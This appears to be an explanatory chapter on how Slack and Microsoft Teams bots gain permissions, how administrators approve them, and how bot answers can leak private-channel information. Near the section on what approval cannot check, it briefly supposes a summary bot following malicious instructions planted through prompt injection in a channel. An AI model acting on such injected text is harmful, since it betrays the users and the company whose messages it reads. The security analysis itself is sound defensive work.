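|---|---|---|---|
| Recap acts as | the signed-in person | itself | itself |
| It can read | channels that person can read | every channel the tenant owns | channels in one team |
| Who may consent | a user or an administrator, depending on the permission and the tenant's settings | an administrator | an owner or member of the team |
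| Where the developer declares it | Entra | Entra | the manifest |

With the delegated permission, Recap's access depends on who has signed in, as with a Slack user token. An administrator can consent for all users, so that they don't each have to review the request. Recap still cannot read #payroll for Ben, because consent does not change what he is allowed to see.

With the application permission, no user's own rights limit what Recap can read. It can read #payroll even if none of the channel's members know that Recap exists. For this reason, Microsoft lets only Global Administrators and Privileged Role Administrators consent to application permissions for Graph.

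Recap runs every Friday, even if nobody asks for a summary. Microsoft recommends application access for apps like this, which should not depend on a particular person being signed in. But the tenant-wide permission would let Recap read every team when it only needs to read one. For an app acting as itself, Microsoft lists `ChannelMessage.Read.Group` as the least privileged permission for the task.

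### How to read a Graph permission name

Longo and colleagues counted more than 300 distinct permissions in Microsoft 365. Most Graph permission names contain a resource, an operation and sometimes a constraint, separated by dots. `User.Read` lets an app read the signed-in user's profile. `User.Read.All` adds the constraint `All` and covers the profiles of all users in the tenant. A permission without a constraint normally covers only the signed-in user's own data.

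Resolve AI's agent for investigating incidents shows why the ending of a permission's name matters. The agent uses RSC permissions in the teams and group chats where people install it. But Resolve AI's *App Permissions* also lists `User.Read.All`, which the app uses to match Teams users with their email addresses in Resolve AI's product. If this is an application permission, it would let the app read the profile of every employee, including those in teams that have never installed it. Teams already gives a bot the email addresses of people in its own team, so a customer could reasonably ask why the agent needs the wider permission.

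Permission names can also mislead. `ChannelMessage.Read.All` is both a delegated permission and an application permission, so an administrator who sees only the name cannot tell whether the app will read Ana's channels or the whole company's. The name `Group.Read.All` does not contain the word "message", but the permission also lets an app read channel messages because every team is built on a Microsoft 365 group.

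The suffix of an RSC permission indicates the type of resource it covers: `.Group` for a team, `.Chat` for a chat or meeting, and `.User` for an individual user. Replacing `.Group` with `.All` in the permission name would extend Recap's access from one team to the whole tenant.

### Resource-specific consent step by step

Recap's developer starts by adding this to the manifest:

```json
"webApplicationInfo": {
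  "id": "Recap's Entra app ID",
  "resource": "any text"
},
"authorization": {
  "permissions": {
    "resourceSpecific": [
      { "name": "ChannelMessage.Read.Group",
        "type": "Application" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `resource` field does nothing, but Microsoft returns an error if the developer leaves it out. The rest of the process runs as follows:

1. A member of the project team adds Recap to the team. Teams shows that person the permissions in the manifest and grants them as part of the installation.
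2. Microsoft 365 records which app received which permission for which team. An administrator can retrieve these records from the address `/teams/{id}/permissionGrants` in Graph.
3. Recap uses its app ID and a client secret or certificate to get a token from Entra.
4. Recap sends the token with its request for messages. Graph allows the request for the project team and refuses it for any team that has not installed Recap.

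The person in the first step decides for the whole team. If Ana consents, Recap can also read what Ben and the contractor write there. If she instead consents to a delegated permission for herself, Recap can read only what she can read.

RSC application permissions also don't depend on the rights of the person who consents. Microsoft warns that an app may be able to do things the user cannot, such as delete a tab (a web page pinned to a channel). If Ben cannot delete a tab but asks a bot with the right permission to delete it, Graph will allow the request. Microsoft tells developers to consider the team owner's intent before making such calls, so the developer has to write any check on what Ben may ask for.

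In Slack, if Recap could read #project-x and post in the managers' private channel, it could also read the managers' conversation. RSC does not fully solve this. If the managers have their own team and add Recap to it, Teams grants the same permissions from the same manifest, including the one for reading messages. But a Teams bot can post without `ChannelMessage.Read.Group`, so the company could use a second app without that permission to deliver the summaries.

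According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, an app can use RSC to read a team or chat only if someone has added it there. Removing Recap from the project team should therefore end its RSC access there, although Recap may keep copies of messages it has already fetched. Tenant-wide Graph permissions are separate and can remain in place after the removal. Microsoft's *Grant and manage consent to Teams app permissions* directs administrators to revoke them in Entra.

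RSC permissions do not appear in the Entra admin center, so administrators have to check them separately. The Teams admin center shows which RSC permissions an app requests. To find out where the app has received them, an administrator can request the grant records for individual teams and chats.

Resource-specific consent (RSC) also has delegated permissions, but none for reading channel or chat messages. They mostly cover what an app does in the Teams client while someone is using it, such as showing content in a meeting or detecting who is speaking. Anyone allowed to install an app in a given place can consent to its delegated RSC permissions there.

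### From team owners to chat members

Microsoft made resource-specific consent (RSC) generally available for teams on 9 November 2020. Kramer (2020), in *Announcing general availability of Microsoft Teams Resource-specific consent and read channel messages*, described it as one of developers' most common requests. They wanted to build apps that could read messages and manage channels "without needing to beg an admin for access to the entire tenant". At the time, only team owners could consent, and 14 permissions were available.

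Microsoft extended RSC to chats in the spring of 2023. According to Microsoft's announcement, published by the IT news site Petri, apps would no longer need organization-wide permissions to work with chats, and chat members could allow an app into only the chats where they wanted it. A chat's RSC permissions can also cover meetings and calls that belong to the chat.

The number of permissions for teams has also grown. Microsoft now lists 20 that an app can use under its own identity. Some let the app read recordings and transcripts of meetings held in the team's channels, so adding an app to a team may expose what people said as well as what they wrote.

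Microsoft's current table gives these rules for application permissions:

- In a team, an owner or a member may consent.
- In a chat, any member may consent.
- In a meeting, the organizer or a presenter may consent.

However, the page with this table also states that only "resource owners" can grant application permissions, and the guide for Teams administrators mentions only team owners. The table is the better source because it is more specific and distinguishes members from owners. Administrators may therefore be wrong to assume that an owner controls the apps in every team.

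Any user can always consent to a small group of low-risk permissions for sending activity feed notifications. A tenant can override the usual rules for all other permissions. Until 2024, a setting in Entra called "group owner consent" controlled RSC for teams, and a separate setting in Graph controlled it for chats. Microsoft (2024) replaced both with settings that Teams administrators could manage through the command-line tool PowerShell. The change began to take effect on 7 March 2024, and Microsoft planned to reach all tenants by 14 April. The guide for Teams administrators still directs readers to the old Entra setting.

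Under the default, `ManagedByMicrosoft`, users can consent to RSC permissions for any app the tenant has not blocked. Microsoft may change this policy as its view of good security practice changes. An administrator can instead choose a fixed setting that allows RSC for all unblocked apps, allows it only for apps with a pre-approval policy, or turns it off. If RSC is off, users cannot install apps that need RSC permissions.

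Microsoft announced pre-approval policies as a preview in June 2024, and they are still in preview. A policy can list the permissions an app may receive and restrict them to teams with a particular sensitivity label. The example company could let Recap read ordinary project teams but not teams labeled confidential. If Recap's developer later adds a permission, an administrator has to update the policy before users can install the new version.

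### Which messages a Teams bot receives

By default, a Teams bot in a channel or group chat receives only the messages that mention it. If Ben writes "@Recap, what did we decide?" in the project team, Recap receives the question but not the discussion before it, so without another permission it has little information to answer with.

`ChannelMessage.Read.Group` applies to a team's standard channels, and `ChatMessage.Read.Chat` to a chat. Microsoft's *Receive all conversation messages* explains that each permission lets the app fetch earlier messages through Graph and has Teams send the bot each new message, even if nobody mentions the bot.

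Microsoft created the permissions for Graph and later added automatic message delivery, first for channels and then for chats (in March 2023, according to Petri). The change could surprise developers who had requested `ChatMessage.Read.Chat` only to fetch messages on demand, because their bots would start receiving every message in a chat after the next installation there.

Microsoft supplied a few lines of code that developers can use to make a bot ignore messages that don't mention it. But this code runs in the bot, after Teams has delivered the message. If the bot runs on an outside company's servers, the message has already left the customer's systems.

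Microsoft also requires apps in its store to explain in their descriptions how the bot uses the messages it reads, and it forbids bots from using these permissions to extract large amounts of customer data. Like Slack's scopes, the permissions do not limit what a bot does with the messages it can read, so these rules depend on review and on the developer's honesty.

RSC gives an app less access in private and shared channels. Installing the app in a team no longer adds it to these channels, so someone has to add it to each one. The developer must also declare support for these channels in the app's manifest.

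Even then, RSC does not let a bot subscribe to new messages in a private channel. In *Teams Bot*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Jesus GL (2026) described a bot that could fetch a private channel's messages with `ChannelMessage.Read.Group`. When the developer tried to subscribe to new messages there, Graph returned a "Forbidden" error. A forum moderator working for Microsoft confirmed that Microsoft blocks such subscriptions under RSC and advised using the tenant-wide application permission `ChannelMessage.Read.All`, which requires an administrator's consent and a separate request to Microsoft.

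That advice works against least privilege. A company that wants a bot to follow one private channel in real time would have to let the bot read every channel in the tenant. Fetching the messages on Friday is enough for Recap's weekly summary, but not for an agent that should react to a problem within seconds.

Apps can also check for new messages at short intervals. In *Bot not receiving message events in shared channels (RSC)* (2026), a Microsoft employee recommended this to another developer, deepak_nayak, whose bot received only mentions in shared channels. The employee suggested checking every 60 seconds and said each app can make at most 60 requests a minute in a tenant. At that limit, an app can check at most 60 channels once a minute.

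The forum answers conflict on whether the tenant-wide permission would help in shared channels. deepak_nayak's app already had `ChannelMessage.Read.All`, and the employee's first reply said that real-time notifications were not available in shared channels. But the same employee later recommended notifications for apps that follow more than 60 channels. A developer who needs prompt delivery in a shared channel should test it before asking an administrator for tenant-wide access.

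### Teams permissions beside Slack tokens

A Teams bot can also ask users to sign in, then act on their behalf with delegated permissions. Since November 2025, Microsoft has let bots do this in group chats, where each person who has not yet consented gets a private prompt. One Teams app can therefore act both as itself and for several users, much as a Slack app can hold a bot token and many user tokens.

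A Teams application permission, like a Slack bot token, lets an app act as itself. But a Slack bot can read only conversations it belongs to, while a Teams app with tenant-wide `ChannelMessage.Read.All` can read channel messages in a team that has never installed it. The team's members therefore cannot rule out such access by checking their list of apps. Treating an application permission as a bot token is the most likely mistake for someone who knows Slack.

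| In Teams | Closest match in Slack | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated permission | User token (`xoxp-`) | A Teams administrator can consent for all users at once. A Slack user token can also read public channels the person has not joined. |
| Application permission | Bot token (`xoxb-`) | The Teams permission can cover the whole tenant, with no need to add a bot to each conversation. |
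| RSC application permission | Bot token plus channel membership | One grant can cover all of a team's standard channels. Slack members add the bot to private channels one at a time. |
| Bot with no RSC permission to read messages | Bot token with `app_mentions:read` | Teams delivers mentions by default. A Slack app must request the scope. |

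## How apps are approved by administrators and platform owners

A company's administrators can keep an app out of the company's conversations by refusing to install it, and the platform owner can do so by refusing to list it or by limiting what it does. Suppose Recap, the bot that summarizes #project-x every Friday, is a commercial product, and Ana wants the project team to have it.

### Approval in Slack

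Under Slack's defaults, Ana can install Recap without approval. According to Slack's *Manage app approval for your workspace*, Workspace Owners on any plan can change this by allowing only apps they have approved. Members can then install pre-approved apps right away, but can't install or request restricted ones. For other apps, owners can let members send requests and can require a comment with each.

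Recap is in neither group, so Ana sends a request to the Workspace Owners and any app managers (members the owners have appointed to help with reviews). Slack's *Manage app requests for your workspace* lists what they see: the app's name, the requester, the scopes and any comments. If Recap's developer has made `files:read` optional, the reviewer can approve the app without that scope.

The reviewer sees the `groups:history` scope but won't know that Ana wants the app only for #project-x unless she says so in her comment. Even then, the comment isn't binding, because approval covers all members and the scope is not tied to one channel.

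Owners with many requests can write rules that approve, restrict or dismiss them automatically, or flag them for a person to review.

If Recap's developer later adds a scope, members may have to request the app again so a reviewer can check the change. If the reviewer refuses, members can keep using the existing version but not the new one. Approval is looser for apps the company builds itself, because their developers can add workflows after approval as long as the workflows use the same scopes.

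If an owner restricts an app that is already installed, such as Recap, members can keep using it until the owner uninstalls it. Slack's developer policy (Slack, 2024) gives the developer 14 business days after a user deletes an app to delete the associated data. The customer cannot check the developer's database, but Slack can demand proof of compliance.

Large Slack customers can group several workspaces in one organization. According to Slack's *Set organization-level policies for apps*, Org Owners can require app approval in every workspace, and if they set no policy, each Workspace Owner decides. Salesforce's *Get started with app governance* explains that administrators can still restrict an app in a single workspace after it is approved for the whole organization.

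Org Owners can also limit installations to apps from the Slack Marketplace, as described in Slack's *Set organisation level policies for apps*. Workspaces have a similar setting, but it does not stop members from creating and installing internal apps, according to Slack's *Manage app settings and permissions*. An employee could therefore write a small program and install it with broad scopes, so a company that wants to review those programs must also turn on app approval.

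### Approval in Teams

Suppose the Teams version of Recap requests the RSC permission `ChannelMessage.Read.Group` to read the project team's messages and the delegated permission `Files.Read.All` to open attached documents. Different people may approve the two permissions.

An administrator first decides whether to allow or block the app. The Teams admin center shows the app's Graph and RSC permissions together in a downloadable list. A Teams Administrator can view the Graph permissions but cannot consent to them. According to Microsoft's guide to this screen, only Global Administrators can consent on behalf of all users, but Microsoft's overview of app permissions also lists Cloud and Application Administrators.

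Administrators can also leave some decisions to users. Microsoft recommends classifying certain delegated permissions as low risk and letting users consent to apps that need only those permissions. Administrators cannot classify application permissions this way.

Microsoft tightened its default consent policy in late 2025. Tenants that use this Microsoft-managed policy now need an administrator's approval before a third-party app can read mail, Teams chats or meetings, according to Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025). An earlier change added the same requirement for files and sites. Tenants with other consent policies keep their own rules, and people who had already consented to an app can continue to use it. Companies also have to set up a request procedure, or blocked users will have no way to ask for approval.

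Under these defaults, Ana needs an administrator's approval before Recap can open files for her. The notice covers delegated permissions but does not mention RSC, which by default lets users consent for any app the tenant has not blocked. Ana may therefore be able to let Recap read everything the project team writes while still needing an administrator's approval before an app can read her own chats.

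A pre-approval policy for RSC can close this gap. Microsoft describes three steps:

1. The administrator makes sure that users can install Recap, since a policy for a blocked app has no effect.
2. The administrator creates a policy with Recap's ID and the permission `ChannelMessage.Read.Group`.
3. The administrator changes the tenant's setting for teams to `EnabledForPreApprovedAppsOnly`.

Until the administrator takes the third step, users can still grant RSC permissions to other unblocked apps. After that, apps without a policy may stop working. Chats have a separate setting.

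Teams is stricter than Slack when an app's permissions change after approval. If a new version of Recap needs another permission that requires an administrator's consent, users cannot use the app until an administrator agrees. Because a delay interrupts everyone's work, administrators have a reason to accept quickly. If the new permission is an RSC permission, the updated pre-approval policy must list the old permissions as well as the new one.

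An administrator who regrets only part of the decision can revoke `Files.Read.All` and leave the other permissions in place.

### Over-broad requests in Microsoft 365

A consent screen lists the permissions an app requests, but the approver has to judge whether the app needs them. One method is to compare the app with others that do the same job. Longo and colleagues tried this on a large scale in *Lost in Permissions*.

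The researchers first had to find out which permissions apps request. In September 2025 they found 8,232 add-ins in Microsoft's Marketplace, 2,595 of them for Teams. The Marketplace described the add-ins but did not fully list their permissions, so the researchers wrote a program that installed apps in a test tenant, accepted the consent prompts and read the permissions from Entra. It worked for 432 apps. They added apps whose permissions were disclosed in the Teams and SharePoint stores, and 285 apps from a university tenant with more than 35,000 users.

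After removing duplicates, doubtful matches and unusable descriptions, the researchers had 1,069 apps with both a description and a permission list. They attribute the gap to poor transparency in Microsoft's stores. That explains part of it, but many installations also failed for technical reasons, and some apps requested no permissions.

The researchers then used software to sort the apps by description into 24 topics, such as file management and workspace booking. Within each topic, they used three statistical methods to look for apps with unusual sets of permissions. All three methods flagged the same 139 apps, or 13% of the total.

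To show which permissions made an app unusual, the researchers gave each permission a "surprise score":

S = [x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p)] / (−log N)

Here x is 1 if the app requests the permission and 0 if not, p is the share of apps in the topic that request it, and N is the number of apps in the topic. In a topic with 64 apps, a permission that only one app requests scores 1 for that app. If eight apps request it, the score is 0.5, and if half do, it is about 0.17. An app can also score highly for omitting a permission that nearly all the others request.

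These were among the requests that the researchers found hard to justify:

| App | Purpose | Permission | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacation Tracker | managing paid leave | `Calendars.ReadWrite` | changing events in every user's calendar |
| Officely | booking desks | `Chat.ManageDeletion.All` | deleting messages in any chat |
| Seismic for Outlook | sharing sales material | `Directory.Read.All` | reading the organization's whole directory |
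| monday.com | managing projects | `UserAuthenticationMethod.ReadWrite.All` | changing how any user proves their identity at sign-in |

The monday.com entry is less certain than the others because the paper's discussion names this permission, but its results table lists a read-only version.

The score measures how rare a request is, not how dangerous it is. Vacation Tracker's access to every calendar scored only 0.30, while its permission to change mailbox settings scored 1. Brochesia and Vizerto looked unusual because they requested only RSC permissions, which few apps in the sample used. Requesting only RSC permissions is good practice, but an administrator who relied on the ranking alone would have marked both apps down for it.

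Comparing an app with similar apps also misses excessive permissions that are common across a whole category. The researchers used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, to check whether apps' permissions matched their descriptions. It flagged HubSpot and Applauz, which were described as notification tools but could read Teams conversations. The statistical methods had ranked both among the most typical apps, because many notification apps request the same access.

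Longo and colleagues also inspected eight flagged apps by hand and concluded that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their case descriptions support a lower number. The four apps in the table clearly asked for too much, Brochesia and Vizerto did not, and a seventh app asked for too little. The eighth, Podio, had broad permissions that fitted its purpose of automating work.

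The study examined only the permissions that apps requested, so it cannot show whether any misused their access. Almost 40% of the AI translation apps requested a single permission, while others with similar functions requested 10 to 20. If a translation app requests many permissions, an administrator can reasonably ask the developer why it needs them.

### Review by the platform owner

Most customers cannot investigate every developer, so they rely partly on the platform's checks. Microsoft validates the apps in its Teams store and can remove a bot from it. But an app can reach Microsoft 365 data through Graph without appearing in any store, so the main barrier is still the consent given within the customer's tenant. Slack relies more heavily on its Marketplace.

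According to Slack's *FAQ* (2025), reviewers install each app and test whether it works as described. They also check that it encrypts its connections, verifies that incoming requests come from Slack, and asks only for data it needs. Slack calls this a "moment-in-time review" and does not inspect the code. After approval, the developer cannot change the app's scopes or web addresses without another review. Developers supply the security information in their listings and certify that it is accurate.

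Slack's *Submission guidelines and requirements* exclude some apps, including those that export or back up messages and those that have fewer than 10 active workspaces and fewer than 20 monthly users. Developers of apps that use generative AI must also disclose which language model the app uses and how long the model retains users' data. These apps may not make decisions with legal, medical or similar effects without human review. They also may not join all public channels by default, so a commercial version of Guide, the bot that answers questions from public channels, would need a different design.

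Slack gives an "enhanced review" to AI apps that request broad access, such as any of the history scopes, but does not describe what the review involves.

### Slack's 2025 terms and rate limits

Until 2025, a developer could avoid this review by selling an app directly to customers. Slack (2024) had only told developers that apps meant for commercial distribution at scale "should be submitted" to the Marketplace. On 29 May 2025, Slack changed its terms to make the Marketplace the only appropriate channel for commercial apps (*API Terms of Service updates*, 2025). The new terms also cover the workaround of giving each customer a template to build a "custom" app. They took effect immediately for new apps and on 30 June for existing ones.

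Slack backed the terms with a technical limit on `conversations.history` and `conversations.replies`, the methods that fetch past messages and threads. Unlisted commercial apps can now call each method once a minute and receive at most 15 objects, such as messages, each time. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) gives the exemptions:

| Installation | Do the new limits apply? |
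|---|---|
| App approved for the Marketplace | no |
| Internal app built by the customer | no |
| Unlisted commercial app installed before 29 May 2025 | no |
| New installation of an older unlisted commercial app | yes |
| Unlisted commercial app created after 29 May 2025 | yes |

These rules come from the current, revised version of Slack's page. In *Clarifying rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps*, Slack promised unchanged limits only for internal apps created before 29 May 2025, but the current page exempts internal apps without a cutoff date.

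An internal app can make at least 50 requests a minute, each returning up to 1,000 messages, so it could fetch 100,000 messages in about two minutes. A new unlisted commercial app would need more than four and a half days to fetch the same number.

An unlisted Recap could work within these limits. If #project-x has 300 messages a week, Recap could fetch them in 20 minutes, plus another hour if 60 of them had threads. That would be too slow for an assistant that has to search old discussions while someone waits for an answer. The limits do not affect new messages that Slack delivers to an app as events.

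The rules are awkward for new companies because a developer cannot list an app that has almost no users. The first customers therefore have to install it unlisted, with slower rate limits. Slack regards unlisted apps as suitable for development and testing, which presumably includes a small trial like this.

### Storage, training and the dispute over Slack's motives

The 2025 terms also restrict what developers do with messages after fetching them. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) lists bans on bulk export and on persistent copies, archives and indexes. Reuters' *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data* reported that firms could still store data temporarily but then had to delete it. Slack later added wording on temporary caching and legally required storage. The Marketplace guidelines are stricter for apps that use Slack's agent interface and direct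 developers to store only metadata.

National Law Review also describes a ban on using the data in language models, but that description is too broad. Slack forbids developers to train models on the data, but its Real-time Search API lets an app find relevant messages and pass them to a model as context. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* explains that the app does this without storing customer information on outside servers.

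The storage rules affected companies such as Glean, which sells search across all of a customer's software. Glean had copied customers' Slack messages into its own index to search them alongside other documents. It told customers that the new terms would allow only one query at a time and make results depend on the quality of Slack's own search. McLaughlin and Palazzolo reported in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that the block applied even if customers had permitted the storage.

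Salesforce said it was protecting customers. A spokesperson told Reuters that AI "raises critical considerations around how customer data is handled", according to Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). Slack argues that bulk copies can expose sensitive information and undermine controls such as private channel membership. The risk is real. If the company removes Ben from #project-x, Slack immediately stops showing him the channel, but the operator of an outside index has to detect the change and apply it correctly. An index also gives thieves another place to steal the messages from.

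Critics see a commercial motive for the limits. National Law Review reported that many in the industry believed Salesforce wanted Slack's conversations for its own AI products, but named none of them. In *Buyer beware*, Abbott called the result "monopoly control" over the tools customers use on their own messages. Abbott was writing on the blog of Zulip, a chat service that competes with Slack, and was wrong to claim that the limits block internal tools, at least under Slack's current rules. But Abbott also asked why Slack did not instead warn customers and require Workspace Owners to approve unreviewed apps. Slack already has an approval system that could do this, and in its customer-protection argument it does not explain why an owner's informed approval should not be enough.

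Slack's developer policy gives the critics some support, because it forbids apps that "replicate or compete with core products". But Salesforce has not kept rival AI out of Slack. Constantin (2026) reports in *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor* that in June 2026 Salesforce was promoting Claude Tag, an AI teammate from Anthropic that works inside Slack, and that some employees worried it competed with Salesforce's own Slackbot and Agentforce. A rival's agent inside Slack still brings people to Slack, whereas an outside index lets them search their messages without opening it. The terms therefore protect Salesforce from competing outside indexes as well as protecting customers from careless copying.

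### What approval cannot check

Neither an administrator nor a Marketplace reviewer sees the code on Recap's servers. If Recap started keeping permanent copies of messages after it passed its tests, the developer would be breaking Slack's rules, but Slack would find out only through an audit, a complaint or a leak.

A one-time test is less informative when an app uses a language model. Recap may summarize a reviewer's sample conversation perfectly and still follow malicious instructions from a prompt injection in #project-x. Slack requires developers to resubmit an app after substantial changes, but it relies on them to report changes on their own servers, such as switching to a different model.

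## Channel membership as the limit on what a bot can read

After an administrator approves a bot for a Slack workspace, the conversations it can read depend on which channels it belongs to. Teams has a similar rule for bots that people add to a team or chat, although an app with a tenant-wide Graph permission can read channels where it was never installed.

### Joining and reading in Slack

An employee can read any public Slack channel without joining it, but a bot has to join first, either by invitation or with the `channels:join` scope. According to Slack's *conversations.join method*, a bot cannot add itself to a channel that is archived or has reached Slack's maximum membership.

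Some commercial bots join many channels this way. Stack Overflow needs `channels:join` only for customers who have turned on automatic joining. Plain's *bulkJoinSlackChannels* lets its bot join, without an invitation, every public channel whose name matches a rule, such as starting with a particular prefix.

The main rules for a bot token with the right history scopes are:

| Conversation | How the bot gets in | Can it post without joining? | What it can then read |
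|---|---|---|---|
| Public channel | a member invites it, or it joins with `channels:join` | yes, with `chat:write.public` | the whole archive |
| Private channel | an existing member adds it | no | the whole archive |
| Direct message with the bot | the person or the bot starts it | not applicable | that conversation |
| Direct message between two other people | it cannot join | only after someone uses its shortcut or slash command there | nothing |

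A bot that joins a Slack channel can read earlier messages as well as new ones. If it calls `conversations.history` without giving any dates, it can page through the channel's full history, except for messages beyond the limit on free plans. People who join a channel can read its past messages too, but when a member adds Recap to #project-x, the bot gains access to messages that people may have written months before they knew a bot would read them.

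A bot can read a group direct message only if it is one of the participants. A reply in GitHub's *Not able to add bots to DMs/MPDMs* says that many of Slack's conversation methods require membership. Participants can later turn the group message into a private channel, and Slack's *Convert a group direct message to a private channel* warns that new members will see the earlier messages and files. A bot added to the new channel could therefore read the original group conversation.

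### Channels shared with other organizations

Slack Connect lets up to 250 organizations share one channel, and all of them can read its history. People outside the company can see its bot in the channel and write to it, and the bot can send them direct messages. They can't use the app's slash commands unless their own organization has installed the app, but Slack notes that they can see whatever a command posts.

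Likewise, if a supplier adds its own bot to the shared channel, that bot receives messages from the example company's staff. Ana can see the bot, which Slack marks with the supplier's icon, but only the supplier's people can remove it from the channel.

Each organization also chooses whether the channel is public or private in its own workspace. A channel that the example company treats as private may therefore be open to every full member of the supplier's workspace. If the company that hosts the channel stops sharing it, both sides keep access to the earlier messages.

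### Joining and reading in Teams

In Teams, adding a bot lets it read only the messages that mention it. To read other messages, it also needs a resource-specific consent (RSC) permission.

| Conversation | How people add the bot | What it can read with the RSC permission |
|---|---|---|
| Standard channel | installing it in the team covers all standard channels | earlier messages, and new ones as they arrive |
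| Private channel | they install it in the team, then add it to the channel | earlier messages on request, but new ones arrive only if they mention it |
| Shared channel | they install it in the team, then add it to the channel | the same as in a private channel |
| Group chat | a member adds it to the chat | earlier messages, and new ones as they arrive |

Owners and members can add apps to a private channel, though owners can restrict this. If someone tries to use an app that is not yet in the channel, Teams prompts that person for consent. In a shared channel, the owner can add apps and let members do so. People from other organizations cannot add apps but may be able to use them.

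Teams sends a bot added to a single channel only the messages that mention it, as Sayali-MSFT (2026) explained on Microsoft's community forum, but the bot may still be able to fetch the others. A bot's silence in a private channel is therefore not proof that it can't read what people write there.

Guests who join a team can see all its standard channels, according to UT Dallas' *Private Channels in Microsoft Teams*, but they cannot join shared channels. People from other organizations can take part in a shared channel through their own organization's account, and every new member can read old conversations.

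### Strengths of membership as a control

Users can see a bot's channel membership more easily than its scopes. Chen and colleagues found that neither platform notified other users when someone installed an app, and that lists of installed apps were often hidden in secondary menus. But a bot user in a channel appears alongside the people there, so Ben can see that Recap is in #project-x without asking an administrator about its scopes.

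People in a channel can also act on what they see. They can decide that a summary bot belongs in #project-x and not in #payroll without knowing the name of a scope. They can add the bot for a week's trial and then remove it, and the app remains available in other channels. An administrator working from a request form would have to guess at these decisions.

Employees expect a person they add to a private channel to be able to read it, and the same expectation is mostly right for a bot. But some Slack bots in a private channel can read only the messages that mention them. The member list does not show whether a bot is limited in this way or copies every message to an outside server.

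Channel membership limits what a bot can read more than where it can write. Chen and colleagues pointed out that Slack checks whether an app belongs to a public channel before letting it read there, but doesn't let users limit whom the app can message directly.

### The audience condition

Like scopes, membership does not control where information goes after a bot has read it. To avoid revealing a private conversation to outsiders, an answer has to meet a further condition:

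audience(answer) ⊆ readers(source), for each source used

Everyone who can see a bot's answer must already have been able to read every source behind it. If even one person lacks access to one source, the answer fails this requirement.

When an answer draws on several sources, only people who can read all of them may see it. In the example company, #payroll has five members and #project-x has 12. If Ana is the only person in both, only she may see an answer that combines the two channels. A bot that joins more private channels can answer more questions, but fewer people may be allowed to see its best answers.

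Suppose Guide, a bot that answers staff questions, belongs to #general and #payroll. The company has given it the `groups:history` scope so that payroll staff can ask about past decisions. Ben asks in #general how much the company has set aside for raises. Guide finds the figure in a #payroll message and posts it in #general.

Slack allows every step because Guide has the right scopes and belongs to both channels. But all 100 staff can read the answer, and only five of them can read #payroll, so the condition fails for the other 95, including Ben.

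If Guide had found the figure in #general, the condition would hold, because everyone who could see the answer could already read the source. It would also hold if a member of #payroll had asked the question there and Guide had answered in the same channel, using messages from either channel.

### Private replies, separate memory and filtering

The company could change Guide in several ways. The results depend on who asks the question in #general:

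| Design | Ben asks | Ana asks |
|---|---|---|
| Guide uses both channels and replies in #general | 95 people see payroll information they should not | the same 95 people see it |
| Guide uses both channels but replies privately | Ben sees it | only Ana sees it, which is safe |
| Guide keeps a separate memory for each channel | safe, but no payroll information | safe, but no payroll information |
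| Guide uses only sources the asker can read and replies in #general | safe, but no payroll information | 95 people see it |
| Guide uses only sources the asker can read and replies privately | safe, but no payroll information | Ana gets the full answer safely |

A private reply limits the audience to the person who asked, but does not check whether that person may read the sources. Filtering sources by the asker's rights stops Ben from getting payroll information, but when Ana asks, the bot can still use #payroll and post the answer to everyone in #general. With both measures in place, whether Ana or Ben asks, the answer is shown only to someone who may read its sources.

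Keeping a separate memory for each channel is simpler. In #general, Guide uses only messages from #general, so everyone who can see the answer can also read its sources. Some agent products also tie tools and credentials to a channel.

This separation has to cover everything Guide keeps. If Guide stores a summary of #payroll, only the five people allowed to read the original messages may read it. Only Guide's own software enforces the separation, because its bot token gives it access to both channels. A programming error could mix the memories, and Slack would still accept the requests.

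Separate memory also makes Guide less useful. Staff in #general could no longer get answers from other public channels, even though all of them can read those channels. The company could let Guide use every public channel when it answers in #general, but the same exception would be unsafe in a channel with guests or outsiders.

Filtering by the whole audience would allow more answers. Before replying in a channel, Guide would select only the sources that everyone there could read. If Ana asked about raises in #general, Guide could answer from the public messages and offer to send her the rest privately. The developer would need to know who can read each source and who will see each answer, which is harder than checking one person's rights.

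### Working out who can read an answer

A channel's audience may be larger than its member list. Suppose the five payroll staff create a public channel called #pay-questions and nobody else joins. Apart from any bots, it has the same members as #payroll, so a bot that compared the two lists would treat an answer from #payroll as safe to post there. But all 100 staff can find the public channel in search and open it. They can even join for a day, using the temporary memberships described in Slack's *Join a channel*, which end automatically.

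The audience for a public Slack channel is every full member of the workspace, plus any guests or outsiders in that channel. For a private channel within the company, the member list is usually enough to show who the audience is. For a channel shared with another organization, the list may not be enough, since that organization can make the channel public on its own side.

Because of guests, even a message from a public channel is not always safe to repeat in another channel. If Guide answers a question in #project-x with a message from #general, all 11 staff in #project-x could have read the original, but the contractor could not, so the condition fails. Slack also lets ordinary members, not only administrators, add a Multi-Channel Guest (a guest who may belong to several channels) to additional private channels.

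Teams developers can check who has access to a channel with two requests described in Microsoft's *Apps for shared and private channels*. The `allMembers` request returns a channel's members, including those who have access through another team. Someone who can reach a shared channel by three routes may appear in the results three times, so Microsoft warns developers not to assume one entry per person. The `doesUserHaveAccess` request checks whether a particular person has access to a channel.

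A bot needs to check file access separately from channel membership. A person may have access to a file in a shared channel without belonging to the channel, and may keep that access after leaving it. The people allowed to see an answer based on the file may therefore differ from those allowed to see an answer based on the messages around it.

Microsoft recommends something close to the audience condition. It advises developers to combine or repost data across channels only when necessary. For example, it says an analytics app should not put private-channel data in a team-wide report unless the permissions are clearly defined. Slack advises apps to expose less information in shared channels by default. Following this advice is up to the developer, because neither platform's permission check enforces it.

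### People who join later

An answer that meets the condition when the bot posts it can stop meeting it when someone new joins the channel. Suppose a private channel called #pay-review has three members, all of whom also belong to #payroll. Guide can safely use #payroll to answer a question in #pay-review. If a member later adds Ben to #pay-review, Ben can scroll back and read the answer, although he has never had access to #payroll.

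A bot with separate memory for each channel mostly avoids this problem, because anyone who joins later can read the old sources along with the old answers. But if someone has deleted a source message, Guide's answer may still repeat it.

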